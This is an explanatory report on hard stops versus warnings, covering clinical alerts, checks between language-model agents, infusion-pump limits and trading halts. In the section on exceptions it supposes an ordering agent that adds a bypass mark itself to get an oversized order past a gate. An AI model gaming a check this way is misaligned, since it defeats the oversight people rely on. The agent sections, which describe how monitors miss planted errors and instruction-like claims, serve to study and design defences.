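Powers and colleagues' review (2018) covers 32 studies of hard stops, including pop-ups and fields that a user must fill in before continuing. The stops improved process, meaning what clinicians did, in 88 percent of the studies that measured it, and improved outcomes in 79 percent of those that measured outcomes. TechTarget reverses those two percentages but also gives a more detailed count. Of 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Both shares are below 79 percent, so that figure is doubtful, and the evidence that hard stops improve health is weaker than the evidence that they change what clinicians do. Some of the reported gains were substantial, however, such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

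Four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, and in three the hard stop worked better. In one of those three, a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. In the fourth study, the alerts reminded staff to renew orders for physically restraining patients. Both kinds of alert improved renewals compared with no alert, but they did not differ in how long renewal took or how many orders staff placed. A hard stop may add less to a reminder to do something than to a warning against doing something, though one study is weak evidence for this.

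None of the four studies compared how often the two kinds of alert caused harm, so they cannot show whether the stronger effect of hard stops on behaviour is worth side effects such as the Philadelphia delays.

Users also found ways around the stops. In one hospital, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a template for their notes. The stop did not increase how often they recorded it, and clinicians said they avoided the template because of the stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In a third study, a hospital made doctors complete a pain assessment, and many took the fastest route through it even when the resulting record contradicted itself. Of the ten studies that examined users' reactions, only these three reported poor acceptance. Where users accepted the stops, researchers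 credited users' involvement in the design and quick responses to complaints, and in one case the rarity of the stop.

It is worse for a doctor to enter a false value to avoid a stop than to dismiss a warning, which at least leaves an accurate record of the risky order. The false value makes the order look safe to everyone who reads it later.

Warnings did better in a newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025). Of its 69 studies of alerts that appear as a clinician prescribes, 58 reported better prescribing. In one randomised trial in Dutch intensive care, alerts tailored to the setting reduced dangerous drug combinations and shortened stays. On this evidence, clinicians respond to some alerts, so a hospital that compares a hard stop with a badly designed alert will overestimate the added benefit of blocking.

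The stronger study designs gave less favourable results. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies that measured prescribing over time. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Bell and colleagues found no randomised trial that tested a passive alert as the treatment, so the favourable results for passive alerts all come from the weaker designs. They also class any alert that demands a response as "interruptive", which groups prompts that a doctor can click through with the Philadelphia stop. The review therefore cannot show how much of the benefit comes from blocking.

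The results also varied with what the alert checked. Alerts about drug interactions improved prescribing in five of the ten studies where Bell and colleagues could isolate their effect. They counted two successes in three randomised trials on interactions, but omitted the NSAID trial, which would make it two in four. Dose-range checks, which most resemble an output bound because they compare a dose with set limits, succeeded in six of seven studies. But those six studies were not randomised, and the one randomised trial found no effect.

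In the studies that Bell and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, but Cara Ray and colleagues (2026) examined earlier reviews of the subject and note that the criteria for recognising it are poorly defined. Overrides that a hospital blames on fatigue may instead happen because the alerts are wrong.

Bell and colleagues found patient outcomes in only 11 of the 69 studies, and seven of those 11 showed a benefit. In one study, surgical-site infections rose after an alert successfully encouraged surgeons to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart operations, though the researchers who reported the rise considered the level acceptable. Warnings can therefore harm patients too. If people follow a warning that is wrong for a particular patient, the result can be the same as if the software had blocked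 the order.

### When a program sends the order

The clinical figures reflect people's decisions. The 57.2 percent in Philadelphia depends on both the block and clinicians' willingness to phone a pharmacist, claim the exception or give up. A purchasing program doesn't include such choices unless its author adds them. If every order must pass through the gate to reach the supplier, the gate holds back every order above the limit, so the retailer doesn't need a trial to estimate compliance.

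The figures for warnings apply even less to automated pipelines. An ordinary program does nothing with a passive message unless a developer has programmed a response. A language-model agent might reconsider an order after a warning, but we can't infer how often from the clinicians' 25 percent. The clinical results apply more directly to a person who supervises the pipeline, such as the retailer's buyer. But the doctors in these trials were responding to alerts about their own orders for patients they were treating. A buyer reviewing a program's order has less reason to defend it and knows less about why it might be right.

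The harm from delay is the finding most likely to apply to automated pipelines, and it could be worse without people in them. A nurse may notice that a patient has not received a drug, but if the retailer's ordering program treats a rejected order as closed, no later program will check for the missing snacks. The retailer can guard against this by giving each blocked order a deadline, after which the gate contacts a named person, then a second if the first does not respond. It should also check what happened after each stop, as the monitoring board did, because a count of blocked orders includes orders the shops needed.

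Exceptions to a hard stop also need careful design. At the Philadelphia hospitals, a clinician could release an order by entering a particular diagnosis. If the retailer's gate similarly let through any oversized order marked "holiday", a fault that marked every order would disable the limit, and an agent told to retry until its order was accepted might add the mark itself. The gate should instead check the date in a calendar that the ordering program cannot edit.

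Each Philadelphia trial tested one rule about one pair of drugs, in hospitals where pharmacists could release a blocked order. A pipeline may have dozens of limits and run overnight with nobody available to release a blocked output. If each limit occasionally blocks a correct output, the delays add up, and neither trial could measure that cumulative effect.

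## Experiments with checks between language-model agents

Language-model agents often rely on a false figure without checking it. In 2026, several research groups planted errors in the text that passes between agents and counted how many reached the final output, to measure how far such errors spread and how much a gate helps.

### One false figure and four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent takes figures from a company's filings, an analyst agent calculates growth rates and ratios from them, a writer agent turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer agent checks the prose for contradictions. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer cannot compare the report with the filings.

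The pipeline answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about real filings. A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, two or three per question. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar use Boeing's cost of goods sold to illustrate the problem. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates from that figure that costs rose by 8.3 percent in a year. The writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound. If the analyst's arithmetic is right, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4 percent. The final report therefore contains a wrong number, a wrong trend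 and an explanation for an increase that never happened, and correcting only the number would leave the other two mistakes.

Two kinds of check then searched each agent's text for the planted errors. The language model GPT-4o acted as a judge and flagged suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with known correct values.

| Text checked | Errors found by the judge | Errors found by the comparison program | Found by at least one |
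|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 percent | 91.9 percent | 97.7 percent |
| Analyst | 60.4 percent | 73.1 percent | 84.4 percent |
| Writer | 53.2 percent | 65.0 percent | 76.3 percent |
| Reviewer | 50.9 percent | 67.1 percent | 76.3 percent |

The performance of both checks dropped most at the first handoff, where the analyst turns raw figures into ratios. Neither check caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 percent) in the final report.

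Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents rework them. Detection may also have declined partly because some false numbers had dropped out of the text, which would be less harmful. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39 percent of the planted figures were missing from the final report even though nothing had checked it.

Using a better model as the judge has limited benefit. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text to four other models, and the share of errors they found ranged from 51.4 percent for Llama-3-70B to 87.0 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. Newer models may find more of these errors, but a model cannot tell by reasoning alone that a believable figure differs from a filing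 it has never seen.

Errors do not always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of two or three agents, without gates, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims, with higher scores meaning more such claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer, and the topics were ones that language models know well. By contrast, the later agents in the finance pipeline had only the previous agent's text and no filing to consult.

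### Gates at every handoff and a check at the end

Singh and Pawar then ran three versions of the finance pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. One version had no check, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7 percent | 58.4 percent | 16.2 percent |
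| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the whole gain to timing because the same number-matching program ran at the handoffs and at the end. But the versions also differed in what happened after the program found an error. At a handoff, the gate attached a correction and an instruction for the next agent to use it. The end check could only record the error, not correct or reject the report. Recording an error does not remove it, wherever the check runs, and the small difference between 60.7 and 58.4 percent is probably due to chance. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of timing, because it compares correcting errors early with only recording them late.

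Much of the 0.51 difference in quality ratings between the end-check and gated reports could also be chance. An end check that changes nothing should not affect quality, yet the reports in that version scored 0.28 higher than the unchecked ones. The gated reports scored only 0.23 lower than the unchecked ones. The gates could plausibly have caused some loss, however, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure without inserting the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The rating covered only internal consistency, so a coherent report about a false figure could outscore an accurate report with a gap.

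The gates also had reference values, and treated a number as correct if it was within 2 percent of one. With these values, they rejected a correct number only once in 266 interventions. Many pipelines have no reference values. A retailer forecasting next week's demand, for example, doesn't yet know the true figure. Reference values are available when a stage copies from a source, as the researcher agent does, because a gate can read the same filing.

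The single wrong intervention also looks less serious than it would in ordinary use, because every report began with two or three errors. If errors were a hundred times rarer and the gates still made one wrong intervention per 140 reports, they would make fewer than three right interventions for each wrong one. The experiment did not include subtle mistakes, and Singh and Pawar expect the gates to catch fewer errors when the false figure is within 5 percent of the true one.

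An experiment would have to use the same response at both positions to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the response. Most of the necessary comparisons are missing.

| Response to a detected error | Gate at every handoff | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Record it | No data | 58.4 percent of errors survive |
| Correct it | 16.2 percent of errors survive | No data |
| Block the report | No data | No data |

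For hard stops, the most useful addition would be an end check that can block the report. Of the 140 reports in the end-check version, 112 contained at least one planted error. A check that found at least one error in each of those 112 would have released no false reports, whereas the gated pipeline released 44. The check could miss some of the false figures, because one detected error is enough to block a report that contains three.

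However, this check would have blocked 80 percent of the reports, and somebody would have had to produce them again. The gated pipeline delivered 96 clean reports without that extra work. A blocking end check would have less of a disadvantage if only one report in a hundred contained an error, because it would hold up far fewer reports.

A hard stop at the first handoff would save more work than one at the end, because the other three agents would never process the false figure. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds, compared with three to five seconds for each agent.

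### Why the later gates found so little

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors will survive a series of gates. It multiplies the shares of errors that escape each one. The first gate caught 75.4 percent of the errors, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent, so the formula gives:

```
0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6 percent
```

This calculation works if the gates fail independently, so that an error that gets past the first gate is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Three independent gates with these rates would catch about 89 percent of the errors. In the experiment, the three together caught 76.9 percent, barely more than the first gate caught alone.

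The gates' failures overlapped strongly. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. If the second gate were independent of the first, it would catch about 44 of those 85, and the third would catch another four. Instead, the two later gates caught only five between them. The second gate did catch about 179 errors in total, but the first gate had already flagged almost all of them and the analyst had failed to correct them.

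This overlap is unsurprising, since all three gates ran the same program with the same reference values. A program that does not recognise "$71.2 billion" and "71,200 million" as the same amount at one handoff will make the same mistake at the next. Likewise, the retailer would gain almost nothing by checking one order three times against the bound of 3,000 cases.

The formula gives a survival rate of 10.6 percent, which is fairly close to the measured 16.2 percent, but this is weak support for it. About 23 percent of the errors escaped all three gates. Agents then left out some of those incorrect figures, but they also ignored corrections to some errors that a gate had caught. The formula includes neither effect, so its prediction that 8 to 12 percent of errors would survive in a gated pipeline of six agents deserves little confidence.

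Gates would fail together less often if they used different evidence. In the finance pipeline, the first gate could compare each figure with the filing, the second could recalculate the growth rates, and the third could look for a source that supports the explanation about supply chains. A wrong number that the first gate misses because of its format might then fail the recalculation.

Singh and Pawar recommend spending on the first gate before the others because it catches the most errors. However, the errors it caught were not always removed. The first gate flagged about three-quarters of the planted false figures, but 70.2 percent of all the planted figures remained in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2 percent without gates. The larger drop came at the next stage, in the writer's text, where 24.6 percent remained, compared with 65.9 percent without gates. The second gate may have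 achieved much of this by repeating corrections that the analyst had ignored.

No version of the pipeline had only the first gate, so the experiment did not test how well that gate works alone. If that gate blocked the handoff until the figure was right, the repetition would be unnecessary, because the analyst would never receive a figure the gate had rejected.

### The value of a trusted number

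*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can stop an error from spreading by noticing it or needs to be given the right value. The test used a chain of calculations in which each step depends on an earlier result. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed every step, and prompts simulated faults between agents.

When a tool was broken, the model did the calculation itself and reached the right final answer in all 30 runs. When the instruction was ambiguous, it succeeded in 30 percent of runs. It never succeeded with three less visible kinds of fault, including a corrupted earlier result and conflicting outputs from two agents. Automatic retries did not help, because the model repeated the calculation with the same fault in place.

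Chen and colleagues then tested a version in which the model received the trusted value from before the fault and could correct the result. Recovery from the hidden faults was 67 percent in the larger of two tests. Without the trusted value, when the model could still correct the result, recovery was 8 percent, the same as with the ordinary methods in the smaller test. The paired runs differed by 58 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 33 to 79), so the trusted value accounts for most of the containment.

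The trusted value also limited how far a fault spread. In seven-step chains, a hidden fault corrupted an average of 4.6 later steps under the ordinary methods and 0.83 when the model had that value. Some of this spread comes from the task itself, since a calculation with a wrong input normally gives a wrong answer. The experiment also used a single model instead of several agents, and the chains had no branches.

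Its main pattern does not seem specific to one model, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also recovered from every tool failure but almost never from the hidden faults. When Chen and colleagues presented the same arithmetic as a loan application, Sonnet recovered from 70 percent of tool failures and never from the hidden faults.

Like the successful version of this test, the finance gates had the advantage of holding the correct values. A pipeline can provide some of this information by passing the original figure, its unit and its source along with each agent's text. A gate at a later handoff can then compare the new text with the original figure. Singh and Pawar did not test such structured handoffs, which might prevent some of the errors that their gates had to correct.

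### Thresholds based on confidence

When a gate has no trusted value to check against, it can use the model's own confidence as a rough substitute. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) tests this as part of CHARM, a set of checks for a five-stage pipeline that looks up documents and reasons from them to answer a question. For each stage, CHARM calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in the output's final sentence. If the score is above a threshold, the gate passes the output to the next stage. Otherwise, it runs a further check first.

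The gate added 38 milliseconds per stage and resolved 74.1 percent of the errors that CHARM sent to it. Other responses resolved more but took longer:

| Response | Errors resolved | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence gate | 74.1 percent | 38 milliseconds per stage |
| New document search | 88.4 percent | 320 milliseconds on average |
| Return to the last clean stage | 91.7 percent | 1.8 times the computing |
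| Independent check by another model | 95.2 percent | Twice the computing |

These rates do not rank the responses fairly because each response handled different cases. CHARM chooses the response according to where the error appears and which checks detect it.

Confidence is a weak way to find errors, since a model can be confident and wrong. On one set of questions, the confidence monitor alone found 38.3 percent of the planted errors, while a monitor that compared each stage's output with the retrieved documents found 61.2 percent. Together, the document monitor and a third monitor, which looked for shifts in meaning between stages, found 79.4 percent. When Mishra added the confidence monitor to these two, detection rose to 86.1 percent.

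To detect sudden increases, the confidence monitor flags any stage whose confidence is more than 0.15 above a running average that starts at 0.5. Under the published formula, a pipeline with a steady confidence of 0.9 would trigger a flag at all five stages, because the average would reach only 0.70 by the last one. Developers who copy this rule would need to choose a starting average that suits their model.

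CHARM's document monitor cannot stop the pipeline by itself. CHARM gives the document and meaning monitors a weight of 0.4 each and the confidence monitor 0.2, and halts when the weighted score reaches 0.55. If only the document monitor reacts to an error, the score cannot exceed 0.4. Requiring a second monitor to react reduces false stops, but it lets through errors that only one monitor can detect. Ugbomeh's sample gate has a similar gap.

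In 1,500 runs with planted errors, the full CHARM system detected 89.4 percent of the errors within one stage of their start. It wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of clean runs and added an average of 215 milliseconds per stage. Automatic repairs resolved 91.3 percent of the errors it detected. CHARM halts the pipeline, but its reported success depends on an almost immediate repair. Mishra also describes sending some cases to a person for approval but does not measure how well that works.

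Most of the test runs contained an error, which is unlikely to be true of a working pipeline. If only ten of 1,000 runs contained an error, CHARM would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 52 clean runs, so only about one flag in seven would be right. That might be acceptable if each flag leads to another document search, but false flags would be much more disruptive if each one held up an answer until a person had read it.

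Mishra also tried CHARM on 50 wrong answers that the pipeline had produced without planted errors. CHARM flagged 38 of them, and a manual review found that an error had spread between stages in 34 of those. In the 12 cases it missed, the error arose at the final stage. This small test was closer to ordinary use, but it included only wrong answers and did not measure whether the repairs worked.

### Blocking a claim without losing the message

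*From Spark to Fire* describes a layer between agents that can block a single statement and let the rest of the message through. The layer splits each message into claims that it can check separately, then compares them with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record gets a green label and passes. One that contradicts the record gets a red label, which holds back the message. One that the record neither supports nor contradicts gets a yellow label.

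Suppose the forecasting agent writes, "Order 40,000 cases. The supplier delivers on Tuesday." The delivery day matches the record, but the forecast in the record is 40,000 packets. The layer holds the message and prompts the agent to correct the quantity. If the agent still writes 40,000 cases after the permitted retries, the layer removes that claim and sends only the delivery day. The purchasing program then needs a fallback for the missing quantity.

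The layer handles yellow claims differently in three settings. In the speed setting, it forwards them labeled as uncertain. In the balanced setting, it investigates those from influential agents, such as one that combines the others' work, and forwards the rest with a label. In the strict setting, it investigates them all, using a knowledge base and a language model. If a claim remains uncertain, the layer can still forward it with a warning but does not add it to the confirmed record.

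The researchers tested these settings on three agent systems, using tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. They did 1,080 runs per setting, each with one planted false claim that was sometimes worded to look like an official instruction. They also tested self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message, and AGrail, a guard that replaces any message it classifies as unsafe with a placeholder.

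| Check | Final output free of the planted error | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, error-free output | Seconds per usable, error-free output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32 percent | 32 percent | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed setting | 89 percent | 88 percent | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced setting | 93 percent | 91 percent | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict setting | 94 percent | 93 percent | 57,610 | 218 |
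| AGrail | 79 percent | 11 percent | 19,902 | 99 |

AGrail kept the error out of most final outputs, but only 11 percent were also usable. Removing a whole message also removes the correct information that the next agent needs. Of these experiments, this test is the closest to a hard stop with no fallback. The researchers adapted AGrail to their test, so a version designed for these systems might do better.

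The strict setting used nearly twice as many tokens as the balanced one and kept the error out of only one more output in a hundred. This suggests that developers can save money by checking influential agents more closely than the others. In two systems where a coordinating agent directs several workers, the infection rate was 100 percent when the error began with the coordinator, but 9.7 and 15.9 percent when it began with a worker. In branching systems like these, a gate on the coordinator's messages may therefore protect more than a gate at the earliest handoff.

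Timing also mattered in a separate test. Agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated text when correction came at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth.

The results also depend on the quality of the first screening. On a set of human-labelled statements, the small classifier that assigns the green labels wrongly passed 2.3 percent of unsupported claims, while GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, passed 20.5 percent. A larger version of the classifier passed none, although a limited test set does not show that it never makes mistakes.

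### Blocking compared with warning

None of these experiments directly compares a hard stop with an alert on the same agent's action. The closest is a test in *From Spark to Fire* that kept the screening but no longer blocked messages or sent them back. Only 3.1 percent of final outputs were then free of the planted error, compared with 2.2 percent without a defence. Runs with screening alone still used 34,991 tokens each, compared with 7,365 without a defence.

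In the main experiment, the full strict setting kept out about 93 percent of the errors that looked like official instructions. Detecting an error was of little use unless the layer also acted on it. But the experiment does not show that blocking works better than a good warning. If the receiving agents did not see the labels, the weaker version only recorded errors without warning the agents about them. The weaker version also neither blocked errors nor requested corrections, so the benefit of the full version may come partly from the rewriting.

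Heng's experiment tested the agents' actions more directly. In it, blocking enforced a command limit, while a visible running count did not. But a count is a mild warning, and an agent might respond differently to a message explaining why an order is probably wrong.

The retailer could test this with simulated orders and the supplier's system disconnected. In the first group, orders would go out with only a log entry. In the second, the purchasing agent would read a warning as the order went out. In the third, the agent would have to answer the warning before it could continue, and in the fourth, the gate would block the order. Every group would contain the same unit error among many correct orders of different sizes. The retailer could then count the wrong orders sent and the correct ones delayed, and time each delay.

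## Operating records: infusion pumps and trading halts

Infusion pumps and stock exchanges have routinely used hard stops for years, and their records cover many more cases than the experiments with language-model agents do. Pump records show how often limits trip and how people respond. Trading records also show how people behave when they can see that a limit is close.

### Soft and hard limits at the bedside

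A "smart" infusion pump, like those in the Helsinki tests, checks each dose a nurse enters against a stored library of the hospital's limits for each drug. The nurse can override a soft-limit alert, but must cancel and start again if the dose is outside a hard limit.

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts between 2014 and 2016 in a 59-bed newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati. They looked only at continuously infused drugs, which tend to be riskier.

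| Limit | Times tripped | Nurse cancelled | Nurse changed the dose or rate | Nurse overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 1,724 | 369 | 8,075 |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 160 | 0 | Not possible |
| Soft minimum | 5,358 | 1,741 | 117 | 3,500 |
| Hard minimum | 34 | 34 | 0 | Not possible |

Nurses overrode 79 percent of the soft-maximum alerts. They cancelled or changed the other 2,093 infusions, about 13 times as many as the hard maximum blocked, so the soft limits may have prevented more errors in total. The hard limits stopped the most dangerous errors. For several drugs, the largest blocked doses were 7 to 29 times the maximum. The causes included misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs running at the same time.

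The 79 percent figure does not show how nurses would have treated a soft alert about a dose 29 times too high. Many of the soft alerts were for doses only 20 to 50 percent above the soft limit and well below the hard one, and some patients needed those doses. One patient accounted for three-quarters of all the alerts in one month, including 827 for midazolam and hydromorphone. Such clusters usually came from patients near the end of life, whose doctors had greatly increased their painkillers and sedatives. The pump had no way to raise a limit for one patient, so nurses had to dismiss the same alert repeatedly. An alert for a real error among them would have looked the same.

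Nurses overrode 71 percent of all alerts in 2014 and 76 percent in 2016, although the limits had not changed much. Melton and colleagues suggest that nurses may have become less sensitive to the alerts, but they consider the change too small to be sure. Some records from the last five months of 2015 are also missing because of a data transmission fault.

Melton and colleagues checked 20 of the 160 blocked overdoses by hand. Fifteen were real discrepancies. In the other five, the nurse was probably trying to prime the pump quickly, which means filling the tube with the drug before the infusion begins. If those 20 were typical, about 120 of the 160 blocks stopped a real error. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 81 to 146, because the sample is so small.

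### How nurses got around the limits

At the normal rate, priming took an hour. Nurses with an urgent case programmed two to four times the dose to finish in 15 to 30 minutes, and the pump treated this as an overdose. These stops were false because nobody meant the patient to receive the drug at that rate. A separate priming setting would have made the workaround unnecessary.

Nurses also ran 13 percent of infusions in basic mode, in which the pump applies no dose limits. Melton and colleagues asked why and learned that the library lacked many of the intravenous fluids in use on the unit. A nurse whose dose the pump had just blocked could also use basic mode, so these pumps enforce hard limits only on infusions run through the library.

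In a newer study of adults, nurses used basic mode far more often. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions from 2023 in five units of a Bogotá hospital that was in its first year of using the monitoring software. A third of the infusions ran in basic mode. In the rest, the pumps recorded 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks.

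Some of the blocked doses were plainly mistakes. The hard limit for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and one attempted dose was 280. The smallest blocked dose was 0.9, which a doctor might have wanted for a very sick patient, yet each counts as one block. Of 1,814 blocks on selected high-risk drugs, 76 percent involved noradrenaline, midazolam or fentanyl. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues write that the system prevented 76 percent of potential adverse events from excessive doses, but their figures do not support this.

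*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest set of records, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The researchers work for the pump maker Baxter.

| | Cincinnati, newborns | Bogotá, adults | 90 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014–2016 | 2023 | 2014–2020 |
| Infusions in basic mode | 13 percent | 34 percent | 4 percent |
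| Soft-limit alerts overridden | 79 percent (maximum only) | Not reported | 93 percent |
| Hard-limit blocks per 1,000 infusions that used the library | 0.6 | 237 | 22 |

The rate of hard stops in Bogotá was almost 400 times the rate in Cincinnati, though nurses there surely did not make 400 times as many serious mistakes. The hospitals treated different patients with different drugs, and they may have set their limits at different distances from ordinary doses. A nurse who hits the limit three times while correcting one dose may also add three blocks to the count. A count of hard stops is therefore a poor measure of a pipeline's errors, and it is even less reliable for comparing two pipelines.

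Souza and colleagues count an alert as a "good catch" if the nurse then changed the infusion, and they automatically count every hard-limit block as one. These blocks make up 68 percent of their 425,898 good catches. When nurses had a choice, they changed the infusion after only 3.6 percent of alerts. Hospitals where nurses used the library for at least 95 percent of infusions did no better on this measure than the others, so getting nurses to use the limits does not by itself make the alerts more useful.

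### What would have happened without the limit

A pump's log records the dose the nurse entered, but not what the nurse would have done without the limit, and some nurses would have noticed the mistake a moment later. The log also leaves out wrong doses within the limits, and it doesn't show whether a dose given by overriding a limit was right for the patient.

*Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies, 11 of them on smart pumps, and concluded that the pumps' effect on errors "remains unclear". It found that hard limits accounted for most of the intercepted errors, and that overrides and bypassed drug libraries weakened the protection.

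One study in that review placed errors in a simulated ward. Nurses using a conventional pump dealt with 38 percent of the wrong doses that were beyond a hard limit, while nurses using a smart pump dealt with 75 percent. If nurses in Cincinnati would also have caught 38 percent of such errors without the limit, the hard maximum stopped about 75 errors that nobody else would have caught, instead of 120. A simulation is weak evidence for that number, but the true figure is probably below 120.

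The retailer can make a better comparison with its own records. For each blocked order, it can check whether a later stage, such as the supplier's own check on unusual orders, would have caught the mistake. It can also let through a random sample of cheap, reversible orders that exceed a limit and track the results, which a hospital could not safely do with overdoses.

### The rules for trading halts

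A stock exchange halt stops everyone from trading, including people whose orders are sensible. American exchanges have changed the thresholds for their market-wide halts several times since 1988. *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, gives the thresholds in force since 2013. These are based on falls in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close.

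| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13 percent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Individual stocks have their own limits, which regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed within minutes. Under the current rule, each stock has a price band, typically 5 percent either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price moves outside the band, trading pauses for five minutes. Traders can still submit and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange does not execute any trades.

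These halts work like software circuit breakers, except that traders can see when the index is nearing the 7 percent fall that triggers a halt, whereas a failing forecasting service receives no warning that a breaker is about to open.

### Why traders may rush towards a limit

The magnet effect occurs when the prospect of a trading halt makes investors sell early, which brings the halt closer. Suppose trading halts when the index is down 7 percent, it is already down 6 percent, and an investor must raise cash today. She can't sell during a halt, so she sells now, at a price she would otherwise have refused. Her sale pushes the index closer to 7 percent, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to do the same.

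In Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, as *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) summarises it, a halt rule makes a halt more likely. The rule leads traders to cancel positions and withdraw from the market, which amplifies the original shock, and the price becomes more volatile as it approaches the threshold.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing developed the idea in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", which MIT Sloan describes in an interview with Chen. They modelled the same market with and without a halt. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell beforehand to avoid that risk. Buyers take on the risk only at a lower price. In the model, this lowers prices generally. As the market approaches the threshold, volatility rises faster and faster, and large falls become more likely than large rises.

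The four researchers then looked for the same pattern in trading data from 2013 to 2020 for a futures contract that closely follows the S&P 500. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and prices became more likely to fall. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

This pattern fits the model, but that does not prove the limit caused it. The index comes near a 7 percent fall only on very bad days, when traders would be nervous under any rules. The data are still useful because the researchers could study every day on which the market moved towards a threshold, not just the few on which a halt occurred.

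A limit could also repel prices instead of attracting them, because traders who want to keep trading may hold back orders that would trip it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the older tests of the magnet effect, mostly on futures markets, as mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also calls the earlier evidence controversial, and its title indicates that it found the opposite effect. It studies daily price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but do not close the market. The paper cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did, perhaps because professionals are better at anticipating when a limit will be reached.

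### What a pause gives people time to do

The case for trading halts depends on what people can do during them. In Greenwald and Stein's 1991 model, a halt delays trades but lets information spread more fully among participants. Potential buyers may not know why a price is falling or how many other buyers there are. If they have time to find out, some may decide that the shares are cheap, and their orders can stop the fall.

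*Critical Market Crashes* notes that a trading halt also gives brokers time to contact clients and obtain new instructions or more money to cover losses. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of futures, can check whether its members can still pay. Neither benefit requires anyone to change their mind about the right price.

Whether a halt helps may depend on why the price moved. Hautsch and Horvath cite an argument by Harris that a halt can reduce volatility when uninformed trading has caused it. When traders are reacting to real news, the halt only delays the move to a new price. The retailer faces the same problem when a large order may come from either a unit error or a holiday, because stopping the order helps if it is an error but only delays it if the demand is real.

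### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then withdrew it.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so an investor stuck during the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before the second halt closed the market until the next day. Chen also argues that 5 percent was too tight for a market whose prices normally vary more than American ones. If ordinary news can bring prices near the limit, traders will often have a reason to rush. A week after the second halt, CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, published the comment *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), which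 supported circuit breakers as a last resort but warned that they can interfere with how prices adjust to important news.

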